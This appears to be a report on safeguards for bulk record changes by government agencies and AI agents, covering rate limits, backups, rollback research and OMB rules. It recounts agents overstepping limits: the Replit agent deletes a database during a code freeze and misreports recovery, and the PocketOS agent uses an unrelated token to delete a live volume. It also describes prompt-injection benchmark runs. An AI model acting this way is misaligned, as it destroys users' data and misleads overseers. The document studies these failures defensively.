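The main decision is how long to lock each backup. Like the undo window for deleted rows, the lock must leave time for people to complain about a wrong payment, so 90 days is safer than 35. If each copy takes two terabytes, 90 daily copies cost about $3,600 a month at two cents per gigabyte, and less if the software stores only the changes.

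Critics object that locked copies preserve errors along with correct data. The agent's wrong amounts enter the backup that night and every night afterward. This does little harm while the agency still has a copy from before the error, but the newest backup is often the wrong one to restore. This is also a reason to keep a few monthly copies longer than the daily ones.

The objection about personal data is stronger, since locked backups may keep an expunged arrest record until the last lock ends. Encrypting each person's data with a separate key solves most of this problem. Without such keys, a 90-day lock delays erasure by up to 90 days, which an agency can defend more easily than a ten-year lock.

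A mistaken lock can be impossible to undo. By default, AWS sets no maximum retention period. An administrator who types 3,650 days instead of 365 locks the file for ten years, and in compliance mode she cannot shorten the period. Anyone with permission to set retention dates can also extend them, and the bulk tool that lifts legal holds can extend them for billions of files. A faulty script or a malicious insider could commit the agency to decades of storage costs and to keeping records that the law requires it to destroy. An agency should use AWS's option to cap retention periods before it locks anything. It should also test its settings in governance mode, where it can still remove a lock, before it switches to compliance mode.

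## Limits on bulk administrative operations, 2025

A locked backup helps an agency recover after somebody has damaged 40,000 records, and the agency can also limit how many records an operation may change before a person reviews the result. Two federal operations in 2025 changed thousands of people's records within weeks. Officials deliberately ordered both, and the agencies later reversed the entries, so the cases show what harm remains after a bulk restoration.

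### The student records

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) runs SEVIS, the database that schools and the government use to track foreign students. The State Department's manual calls it the definitive record of a student's status, which is permission to stay in the country. A visa is a separate document that lets the student enter.

In mid-March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security began comparing about 1.3 million student records with a police database, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*. The police database also lists missing persons and people whom prosecutors never charged. Andre Watson, the official whose staff ran the comparison, described it to a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025). Between 10 and 20 employees,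 helped by contractors, ran the names in batches over two to three weeks. They got more than 16,000 hits, kept about 6,400 after checking that both records concerned the same person, and sent these to the State Department in daily spreadsheets.

On April 1 at 4:58 p.m., Watson sent a list of 735 names. The State Department replied at 3:35 the next afternoon, asking how to prioritize revoking the visas that were still valid and asking DHS to end the SEVIS records of the students who had no valid visa. Fifteen minutes later, or about 1.2 seconds per person on the list, a DHS division chief ordered staff to end everyone's record.

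ICE started about six such terminations in 2024. It started about 5,500 between January and early May 2025, according to testimony in the same court's *Bushireddy v. Lyons*. Mansi Bushireddy, the student who brought that case, had once faced a shoplifting charge, which the spreadsheet marked "DISMISSED". The regulation on criminal activity requires a conviction for a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year. A later check found only 23 cases in which staff had matched the wrong person, so the main fault was the rule they applied, not the matching.

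By the end of April, students had filed about 60 lawsuits. ICE then reactivated all the records, backdated to the day it had ended them. This restored the students' status on paper, but it did not cover their legal fees or make up for the classes that some schools had told them to miss. More than 3,000 students had also lost their visas, which the State Department did not restore, so any who leave the country need a new visa to return. Universities are suing over the revocations, and a judge in Boston has let their case proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal*.

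SEVIS also keeps a permanent history, so a restored record still shows the termination. In *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026), the judge cited this as one reason restoration had not removed the harm. The termination entry should be kept because it is also the student's proof of what the government did. But an official who reads "terminated" may stop there, so the restoring entry should clearly mark the termination as an error.

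The government's lawyer argued that a termination was only a red flag for further investigation and that Akshar Patel, another student, had been in the country lawfully throughout. But the reason recorded for Patel's termination was failure to maintain status, and DHS told students in that position on its website to leave at once or apply for reinstatement. If the department wanted a red flag, it needed a separate field that would start a review without changing the student's status. The judge similarly asked why the department had not simply written to the universities.

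### The file of the dead

SSA confirmed to its inspector general that in April 2025 it added 6,231 living immigrants to its death records (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025). DHS had supplied the names and said these people's parole, a temporary permission to be in the country, had ended. The aim was to get them to leave, according to Weissert and Hussein (2025).

The Commerce Department sells SSA's death data, updated weekly, to about 230 companies and agencies, including banks and the three credit bureaus. Banks use the data to close dead customers' accounts and recover debts from their estates, according to American Banker's *Changes to Social Security death list will affect banks*. The article describes Joyce Evans, a Baltimore woman whom SSA mistakenly declared dead. According to her lawyer, she lost her house, her bank accounts and her Medicare.

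According to the Daily Herald, a White House official expected employers, landlords and banks to treat the immigrants as dead too, and said that almost 1,000 of the immigrants were on Medicaid. In a disclosure published by Blumenthal and Warren (2026), former SSA executive Jeremiah Schofield said that a death entry normally freezes a person's bank account and cards, stops their benefits and makes it impossible for them to work legally. The inspector general did not report how many of the 6,231 people lost an account or a job.

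After the Social Security Administration (SSA) misclassified certain immigrants as dead in 2025, nearly three dozen of them went to its offices within about ten days, proved they were alive and recovered their records, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* (2025). SSA removed the other death entries in early June, after about two months. From June 23 it marked the same people's Social Security numbers as belonging to someone without current immigration status, and banks that check such a number now see it as "unverified".

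SSA therefore corrected the false death records but did not return people to their earlier position. The correction does not reopen an account that a bank closed in April. People whom SSA mistakenly lists as dead can get a notice to show their bank, but SSA seemed unlikely to issue one to this group.

### Previews and batch caps

A preview runs the selection without changing anything and shows the operator how many people the change would affect. For the AI agent in the running example, it might read "40,000 people, all decreases, $12 million a month". The operator then has to type 40,000 to continue, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking "yes".

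A good preview also draws a random sample for someone to check. Schofield alleges that in late April 2025 DHS sent SSA a second list, of 2.7 million people to mark as dead. He looked up 25 of them and found that most were citizens or permanent residents, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's DOGE Allegedly Planned to Mark 2.7 Million Living People*. All were alive, the Daily Herald reported. If he chose the names at random, and more than about 11% of the people on the list had been dead, he would have had less than a 5% chance of finding all 25 alive. SSA denied that it had planned to mark these people as dead, according to the Miami Herald, and when Schofield left in October 2025 he knew of none who had been marked.

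A batch cap sets the largest number of records that one command may change. The software opens a transaction, runs the command and counts the changed rows. If the count is over the cap, the software undoes the changes instead of committing them. This catches a common mistake in which a programmer means to update one county but leaves out the condition that names it.

### The token bucket and the automatic stop

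The token bucket algorithm is a standard way to limit changes per hour. The software keeps a counter, called the bucket, which in this example gains 500 tokens an hour, or one every 7.2 seconds, and holds at most 100. When a request arrives, the software adds the tokens accrued since the previous request, without exceeding 100, and then removes one for the change. If the bucket is empty, the request has to wait.

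No one can change more than 100 + 500t records in t hours, or 4,100 in eight hours. Clerks can still enter a small backlog quickly, because a full bucket allows a burst of 100. A plain count that restarts every hour is weaker because it would allow 500 changes at 9:59 and another 500 at 10:01, while the bucket would allow about 116 in those two minutes.

A rate limit only slows the work, whereas an automatic stop halts it until a person restarts it. To decide when to stop, the software compares the current count with the usual range. If clerks reduce payments for 0.5% of the million recipients in an ordinary month, they make about 30 reductions per working hour. A threshold of 100 an hour would have stopped the agent, which was making 5,000 an hour, after 72 seconds. It would not stop a fault that produced 50 wrong reductions an hour.

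ICE usually made six terminations a year, so nearly any threshold would have stopped the first spreadsheet. A threshold is harder to set for the death file. The weekly update had averaged about 11,000 records, so 6,231 extra ones would have increased it by more than half. But from mid-March 2025 the updates had grown to millions of records, and nobody would notice 6,231 more in a file of that size. The reason for the growth was unclear at the time, but SSA's cleanup of missing death dates is a likely cause. The software should therefore count different kinds of entry separately, for example deaths of people who had wages or benefits in the past year.

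### Splitting the caseload into cells

Engineers can also divide the caseload into cells and give each login access to only one. The cells are permanent, unlike the stages of a canary release. With 50 cells of 20,000 people, the agent could have made at most 20,000 wrong cuts, however long it ran.

Cells make reports on the whole caseload slower to produce, and cases where a person moves from one cell to another need careful handling. Cells also give no protection if the agency starts 50 copies of the same faulty agent at the same moment, one in each cell, so the copies have to start at different times.

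### The exposure formula

The number of records harmed equals the rate of wrong changes multiplied by the time until someone stops them, up to any cap:

H = min(r × t, C)

With r at 5,000 changes an hour, t at eight hours and no cap, H is 40,000 changes. At 500 changes an hour, H is 4,000. A cap of 1,000 changes a day reduces H to 1,000 at either rate.

The outbox hold described earlier limits how many people receive a wrong letter. If letters are queued at r per hour and the error is detected after t hours, a hold of h hours lets r × (t − h) letters go out, or none if h is greater than t.

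| Wrong cuts per hour | Hold | Wrong records after eight hours | Letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 5,000 | 2 hours | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| 500 | None | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 500 | 2 hours | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Either | 24 hours | 40,000 or 4,000 | 0 |

The formula can overstate the benefit of a low rate, because t may depend on r. Suppose staff notice an error only after 2,000 people have wrong records, and then need two hours to stop the agent. At 5,000 people an hour, 12,000 end up with wrong records, and at 500 an hour, 3,000 do. The whole difference of 9,000 arises during the two hours it takes to stop the agent. A low rate helps most when errors are caught by a check that runs at a fixed time, such as a comparison every evening.

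The formula gives a rough estimate of how a limit would have affected the student records. Manoj Mashatti learned on April 2 that ICE had ended his record, and on April 17 a judge ordered ICE to restore it. With a limit of 50 terminations a day starting on April 2, ICE would have ended about 600 records by April 17, although the lawsuits might have come later if fewer students had been affected.

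A hold works only if somebody learns of the error while it lasts. SSA could keep a death entry out of the weekly file for two weeks if no death certificate or family report supports it, but it would also have to write to the person's address to ask whether they are alive. If the person had died, banks would find out two weeks later, which would give fraudsters more time to use the account.

### How staff get around a limit without meaning to

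Staff often work in batches for ordinary reasons. DHS sent names to the State Department each day as it finished them, and a cap of 1,000 per batch would not have blocked the list of 735. The limit has to apply to the total number of changes of one kind over a day or a week.

An agency may run several agents to get through a queue. Ten agents with a limit of 500 changes an hour each can make 5,000 an hour, so all logins have to share one limit. When a job is too slow, a programmer may run it at night through a direct database login, bypassing any limit set only in the caseworkers' application or in the software that connects the agents to their tools.

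The limit therefore has to sit in the system of record. Engineers revoke every login's write access to the payment table and allow changes only through one stored procedure, a small program inside the database. The procedure takes a token from a shared bucket and changes the record in the same transaction. Changing the procedure should require two people. The bucket can become a bottleneck when many programs request tokens at once, but handing out tokens in blocks of ten mostly solves that.

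The procedure has to count the people whose payment would change, not just the rows, because one changed row in the table of benefit rates can reduce a million payments. It therefore has to run the preview before it accepts the new rate.

### The device wipe at Stryker

When an agency buys software that includes bulk commands, the supplier decides what limits are available. On March 11, 2026, attackers disrupted the global operations of Stryker, an American medical equipment maker, as Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) confirmed. They wiped data from thousands of company devices through Microsoft Intune, which administrators use to manage laptops and phones, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They reportedly used Intune's built-in remote wipe, which companies need for lost laptops, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*.

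A week later CISA (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency, advised organizations to restrict what each administrator can do and to which devices, to strengthen logins, and to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping. Limiting each administrator to certain devices is a form of cell. Requiring approval forces an attacker to steal two accounts, unless the second administrator approves the request without reading it. The advice sets no limit on the number of wipes. A help desk would rarely need more than 20 an hour, and with that limit an attacker would take more than four days to wipe 2,000 devices.

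### Cost-of-living increases and disaster payments

The main objection to limits is that governments often have to act on everyone at once. At 500 changes an hour, the yearly increase for a million recipients would take 83 days around the clock. After a hurricane, 60,000 households would wait up to five days for emergency money. Repairing a mistake is a bulk operation too, and restoring 40,000 amounts at that speed would take 80 hours.

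The agency can approve in advance a plan that raises the cap for one operation. For a 2% increase, the plan would specify that every payment rises by 2%, that no payment falls, that between 990,000 and 1,010,000 people are affected, and that the monthly total grows by about $24 million. Two officials sign it, and it expires after one weekend. The procedure checks each change against these terms, so an agent that tried to cut someone's payment to $900 that weekend would fail despite the higher cap. A plan for disaster payments can be ready before the storm season, with only the counties and the date left to fill in. A plan for repairs would only allow each record to be returned to its saved earlier value.

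Senior officials wanted both 2025 operations and could presumably have found two people to sign a plan. One SSA executive who objected to the death entries lost his job, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, citing The Washington Post. The software can, however, require evidence for each change. If a death entry needs a date of death and the name of whoever reported it, then marking 6,231 living people as dead means inventing 6,231 dates. Few clerks would do that by accident, and an auditor can look up the dates afterward.

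## AI agents with the power to delete and change records, 2025 to 2026

Staff carried out the bulk operations of 2025 on officials' orders, but an AI agent with the right login can do comparable damage by itself. Between July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted the live databases of three organizations outside government: a network for software founders, a community that runs online courses, and a supplier of car rental software. Early accounts in each case suggested that the data was permanently lost, but all three organizations recovered it.

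### Replit and the rollback that worked

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the network SaaStr, was using it to build an application. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, but the agent deleted his live production database. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then wrote that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data and suspected that the agent had made up its answer or lacked information about recovery options. LatestLY quotes his correction: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

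If a code freeze exists only in an agent's instructions, the agent can still make changes because its login still works. An agency that wants a freeze has to withdraw the agent's write permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes in that direction, including automatic separation of the live and development databases and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. Staff also need recovery instructions they can read without asking the agent. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback that covers "any database changes", so Lemkin apparently had a better source on recovery than the agent.

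### DataTalks.Club and the wrong list

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, manages its servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment from a written description. Terraform lists everything it has created in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on the list. Grigorev recounts the deletion of a production database in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata.

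On the evening of February 26, 2026, Grigorev had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, add a new website to the setup that already ran the course platform. The agent had advised him to keep the two apart, but sharing saved $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left the state file, Terraform's list of existing equipment, on the old one. Without that list, Terraform treated the equipment as missing and began to build it again. Grigorev stopped the process and told the agent to delete the duplicates.

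While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced Terraform's current list of resources with the list for the live system. The agent then ran the destroy command as a simpler way to finish. Grigorev let it run because he believed it would delete only the duplicates. It deleted the database, the network and the automatic backups.

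Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. It became a disaster because nobody read the list before the command ran. Sealing the command, as dual authorization does, would not have helped if the seal covered only the words "terraform destroy", because the words stayed the same while the list of what to delete changed. An official who approves "cancel every award in batch 12" has the same problem if another program can still add awards to the batch.

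Grigorev's console showed no backups, but Amazon's support staff found one and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, nevertheless describes the data as lost.

He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and he keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple count. The count shows only that the database opens, and would not reveal wrong payment amounts.

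### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS supplies software to car rental businesses. On Friday, April 24, 2026, it was using an agent in the Cursor code editor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. AI Incident Database (2026) carries a report of the sequence, which misdates it by a day:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and could not continue.
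2. Instead of stopping to ask, it searched the code and found an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to an online service. The file had nothing to do with its task.
3. It used the token to send one request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, to delete a storage volume.
4. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database. The backups disappeared from view too.

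The deletion took nine seconds, and the crisis that followed lasted 30 hours. PocketOS's founder said the company had created the token only to add and remove web addresses. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that it was an account-wide token, the most powerful kind Railway offers. He concedes that the token-creation screen did not make the choice obvious.

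Railway already had a safeguard against this mistake, but only on its dashboard. A volume deleted there stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while a deletion through the API took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on April 13, and in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee replied that such deletions were permanent. The safeguard therefore did not cover scripts or agents that deleted volumes through the API.

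According to Tom's Hardware, Railway recovered the PocketOS database, so the early reports of permanent loss were wrong. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies at another site in case a data center fails.

The API now also waits 48 hours before deleting a volume, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), and Railway delays the deletion of backups too. During that time the volume is frozen, and administrators can cancel the deletion through an emailed link, as a reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* explains. For a government office, 48 hours is too short, because if an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the window closes at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone has opened the email. Keeping two terabytes for a week would cost about $10 at the storage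 price assumed earlier.

In all three cases, the most immediate information about recovery was wrong, whether it came from the agent's own message, Amazon's console or Railway's dashboard. Staff who believe it may start retyping records from paper or reuse the disk that still holds the data, so they should ask the hosting company first. The company may not be able to recover the data, so an agency also needs its own locked copy.

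### Rewinding the agent and rewinding the world

An agent works from a text that contains its instructions, the results of its tool calls and its conclusions so far. Zhai and colleagues point out that software can always cut this text back to an earlier point, but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the world. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that a man has died, ends his pension and mails his wife a letter of condolence. The software can instantly delete the conclusion from the agent's text, but that does not restore the pension or take back the letter.

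Their algorithm deals with a user who changes the instructions halfway through a task:

1. Go through the completed steps and find the earliest one that conflicts with the new instructions and has no exact inverse.
2. Reverse or compensate for that step and the steps after it.
3. Cut the agent's text back to just before that step.
4. Plan the rest of the task again.

Tests of the algorithm used tasks such as planning an event, with simulated tools and a language model as judge. The algorithm scored 3.07 out of 5, against 3.17 for undoing everything and starting over, a difference that was not statistically significant. It discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, while starting over discarded 11.41, or 14.6 times as many. The algorithm also processed about 17% more text. As published, it undoes steps in the order they happened, but an agency should undo them in reverse order, as a saga does.

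Rewinding the agent's own text often isn't enough even to stop the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judged that rewinding would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that a restored agent would follow again. These figures are rough because an AI system made the judgments. Similarly, if a badly worded prompt caused the agent's cuts to 40,000 payments, restoring the agent to that morning would start them again.

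### Payments that a restored agent repeats

A restored agent can repeat a payment because the text recording the first one is gone. The usual defense, an idempotency key, is less reliable with agents, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* explains. An ordinary program resends the same request, but a language model writes a new one, which may differ. If the first request gives the reason as "hardship" and the second as "emergency", a key computed from the whole request will differ, so the bank won't recognize the repeat and will pay twice.

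The remedy is to record every external effect in a place that restoring the agent does not change, and to check that record before releasing a new one. The agency's own software should build the key from the facts of the payment, as described earlier, and ignore any key the model supplies. Restoring the agent then removes its mistaken conclusions but keeps the record of what it has already sent.

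When an agent keeps notes from one task to the next, staff need to repair its notes as well as the records. Suppose the agent saved a note that any income above $800 reduces the benefit by $300. Staff can restore all 40,000 amounts, but the agent may use the note to make the same cuts next month. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works, about 6%, exposed any rollback mechanism. The survey covers a selected set of works, not the whole field, but most of those works concern how agents store and retrieve information. An agency that buys an agent with a memory should ask the supplier how to find and remove every note the agent made on a given day.

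### Sagas and undo agents

The saga is a 1987 method of undoing a long task step by step. SagaLLM, which Chang and Geng introduced in 2025, applies it to groups of AI agents that plan a task together. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a language model in SagaLLM writes a compensating action for each step while it builds the plan. The software saves checkpoints as the plan runs, and if a step fails, it carries out the compensating actions in reverse order.

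*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that SagaLLM can't recover agents that run fixed program code, with or without prompts. This is a serious gap for a benefits agency, where ordinary code should do the calculations. A model may also write a compensation that looks right but is wrong, as in the earlier example of the $300 supplement. A programmer should therefore write and test the compensations for payments in advance, and the agent should only choose among them.

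STRATUS, from Chen and colleagues, repairs faults in cloud computing systems. It divides the repair into short transactions and saves the system's state before each one. While the repair agents work, a separate Undo Agent records the commands they run. STRATUS then scores the severity of the system's problems and, depending on the score, either keeps the changes or has the Undo Agent reverse them, starting with the latest.

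A benefits agency could use this design if it measured the share of people whose payment fell. If an AI agent cut 40,000 payments, that share would jump in the first transaction, while a measure of server health would show no problem. The design also needs the outbox to hold letters until the software has taken the measurement, because the Undo Agent can't reverse a letter that has already left.

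### POLAR's search for an inverse

Kang and colleagues' own system, POLAR, looks for a way back before the agent acts. A person first writes down, for every tool that changes something, whether an exact inverse exists, whether it works only under some condition, whether another action can compensate with some loss, or whether the effect is irreversible. When the agent proposes an action, the software does the following:

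1. It looks up the action that would reverse the proposed one. If the agent has proposed several, it works back from the latest.
2. It checks the current data to see whether the conditions for each reversal hold.
3. It scores each reversing step. An exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in the entry, which is between 0 and 1. A compensation scores w × (1 − loss), and an irreversible action scores 0.
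4. It gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step, and refuses the action if that is below 0.80.

For example, if w is 0.95 and the compensation loses a tenth of the value, the score is 0.855 and the action goes ahead. If it loses a fifth, the score is 0.76 and the software blocks the action.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, using six language models. It improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business, while a simpler system based on SagaLLM's compensations improved it in seven. POLAR's clearest gains were at the airline, where four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the shop, one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213, probably because the software kept refusing returns and exchanges that customers were entitled to ask for.

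Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In another test, the researchers kept only the rules for exact inverses. The airline's tools had no exact inverses, so the software refused nearly every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same tests. The weaker models made so many mistakes that blocking nearly all their changes worked about as well as checking each one. A benefits agency can't adopt that policy, because most of what it does for people, including paying them, has effects outside its systems. POLAR also never runs the inverse it finds, so it only predicts that the undo will work.

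### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?*, the November 2026 preprint by Waghmare and Sufi, grades actions in five classes. The last column applies them to the benefits agency:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, since the action changes nothing | Act freely | Looking up a payment |
| R1 | The agent restores the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone | Changing an amount before any file goes out, with the old amount saved |
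| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Paying $20 too little, if arrears can follow at once |
| R3 | Another person has to help, or the effort has no clear limit | Ask every time | Removing a caseworker's access |
| R4 | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Never act alone | Disclosing a woman's secret address |

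R1 requires the three conditions for a clean undo given earlier. Software assigns any unknown tool to R4. A saved copy can move an action to R1 only if the software confirms the copy before the action runs, and no copy can lower the class of a disclosure. Of the 203 tools in the draft registry that change something, 115 are in R4, 39 in R3, 18 in R2 and 31 in R1.

A benefits agency would have to make the class depend on the date, because cutting an amount is R1 on the 20th of the month but at best R2 once the agency has sent the payment file. It also couldn't follow the preprint's convention for incidental notifications, which grades a change by whether the data can be restored, even if the change sends out a message. When an agency cuts someone's benefit, its software usually mails a letter, so the convention would class the cut as R1 even though the letter has told the recipient that her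 income is falling. If the agency holds letters in an outbox, the cut can stay in R1 until the hold ends.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested several undo procedures on small databases and on Git, a program that tracks changes to files. In Git, when an agent saved a change and a colleague then saved another, the instruction to undo the latest change removed the colleague's and left the agent's. A database procedure worked better. It restored the old value if the agent's value was still there, and did nothing if someone had changed it since. For the benefits agency, the command would be "set this woman's payment to $1,200 if it is still $900". This would safely reverse most of the 40,000 cuts and leave a short list for clerks. It could still wrongly restore $1,200 if a clerk had reviewed the case and confirmed $900 as correct, so the software should compare the number of the last change as well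 as the amount.

### How often the agent has to ask

Grading actions is useful only if people can handle the approval requests that follow. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an agent in two public benchmarks. The agent had an ordinary task in 1,209 runs, and the testers had planted hostile instructions in the rest. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of these successes to a particular action.

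| Rule | Attack actions that triggered a request, of 29 | Requests in the 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

Once the agent has read any data, the session guard also asks for approval before any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. It caught all 29 attack actions with only nine more approval requests than the simpler rule, which asks before every change and caught 18. The guard caught the other 11 only because it treats opening a web page as a possible leak, since loading a page can send data to whoever runs the site. An approval request stops an attack only if the person who receives it refuses.

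Under the guard, the harmless runs produced almost 1.6 approval requests each, and the agent would have finished without asking anyone in only 119 of the 770 that had succeeded. At that rate, a benefits agent handling 10,000 cases a day would send about 15,700 requests. Reading them at two minutes each would take 65 people working full time, though approval fatigue is the more likely result.

Saving the earlier state should reduce the number of approval requests, because the agent can do R1 actions without asking. In the recorded runs it removed one of the harmless requests, but few of the actions in those runs were suitable for this. A benefits agent would mostly change the agency's own database, where the software can save every old value. The reduction could therefore be much larger, although the recordings aren't enough to estimate how much.

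The preprint's evidence is thin in other ways. Its authors built the system they evaluated. When Sufi rechecked a sample of the draft labels in their registry, only about half held up. The recordings all come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Replaying them can't show what a newer agent would do, or what any agent does after someone refuses its request.

### A test on benefit records

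These studies ran on simulated shops and airlines, text files, small databases and recordings of earlier tests, and none used a benefits system. Waghmare and Sufi tested only one writer at a time and left out cases where saved copies had expired or permissions had changed since the mistake. None of the studies measured what happens to a person whose payment is wrong for the three days a repair takes.

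An agency could test much of this before giving an agent write access to real records, using a copy of its software with 10,000 invented recipients and all outgoing messages blocked. Over a simulated working day, scripts would enter the clerks' usual changes while the agent worked through its own cases, and testers would plant 100 wrong changes under the agent's login. Some of these should be in records that a clerk edits a few minutes later, and some should go into a simulated payment file before anyone notices.

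In the evening, staff who don't know which changes are wrong would find and repair them, using only the log and the agency's normal tools. The testers would then count the remaining wrong amounts, the duplicate payments and the hours the repair took. They should also compare every record a clerk changed with what the clerk entered, because a repair that restores all 100 amounts but wipes out 30 of the clerks' changes has failed.

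## What government rules require on rollback, override and recovery in 2026

A US federal agency that gives an AI agent write access to benefit records must follow two sets of binding rules. The AI rules mainly cover whether people can oversee and stop the agent, while the information security rules cover whether the agency can recover a failed system. Neither set requires the agency to be able to undo thousands of wrong changes made by a system that is working normally. Three advisory texts from 2026 come closer, but agencies are free to ignore most of their recommendations.

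### OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI

On April 3, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, issued its AI rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for an agency decision or action that has legal or binding force or otherwise materially or significantly affects people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including deciding whether someone remains eligible for an ongoing benefit, so the agent that cut 40,000 payments would almost certainly qualify.

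Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to such uses:

| Practice | What it means for the benefits agent |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Try the agent under realistic conditions and prepare a plan to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Document its purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, have someone outside the development team review this, and have an official sign to accept the risk |
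| Monitoring | Test the agent and have people review it periodically, where feasible |
| Training | Teach the staff who operate it to interpret its output |
| Human oversight | Make sure that people can intervene, and add a fail-safe "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" |
| Appeals | Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

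None of the seven requires the agency to save the amounts that the agent overwrites. A fail-safe limits further harm, and an agency could meet the fail-safe requirement with either an automatic stop after 100 reductions in an hour or a switch that a supervisor has to press. The automatic stop would have halted the agent after 72 seconds, while the switch would have worked only after somebody noticed the error, which took eight hours.

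The appeals practice helps one person at a time. If one in ten of the 40,000 people complains, 4,000 get a review, but the practice does not require the agency to look for the other 36,000. If all 40,000 appealed and each review took half an hour, the work would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years for one clerk. The monitoring practice goes further, because it requires "appropriate mitigations" when an agency finds a problem. An official could read that as a duty to repair every affected record, but OMB does not define the term.

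If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function, and it needs a plan for this. Stopping the agent is simple if its login can be revoked, but someone then has to do its work. At five minutes a case, replacing an agent that handles 10,000 cases a day would take about 104 clerks. An agency that has let those clerks go will be under pressure to switch the agent back on before repairing it.

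### Waivers, pilots and what counts as a principal basis

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they followed the practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of them by finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

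Pilot programs are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable, and let people opt in or out when possible. OMB does not say how large a limited pilot can be. A pilot with 1% of the example agency's caseload would include 10,000 people, who need their payments on time as much as everyone else does.

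How agencies interpret "principal basis" matters as much as the exemptions. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies to use more AI in recruitment. Its chief information officer said agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, according to Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026). In OPM's view, an AI output is generally not a principal basis if an authorized official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, according to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*.

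OPM's advice concerns hiring, but a benefits agency might similarly conclude that an agent's changes are not high-impact because a clerk approves each one. Under OMB's text, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, which makes that conclusion harder to defend. It would also depend on whether the clerk independently reviews each change. If the log shows that half the approvals took under four seconds, those approvals were not independent reviews.

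Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the growth came from a change in reporting at NASA, whose count rose from 18 to 425 after it began to include research projects. Most of the reported uses were pilots or not yet deployed, so many of the high-impact ones may not have had to meet the minimum practices in full. Agencies also differed widely in how they disclosed high-impact uses.

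### What M-25-21 leaves to other rules

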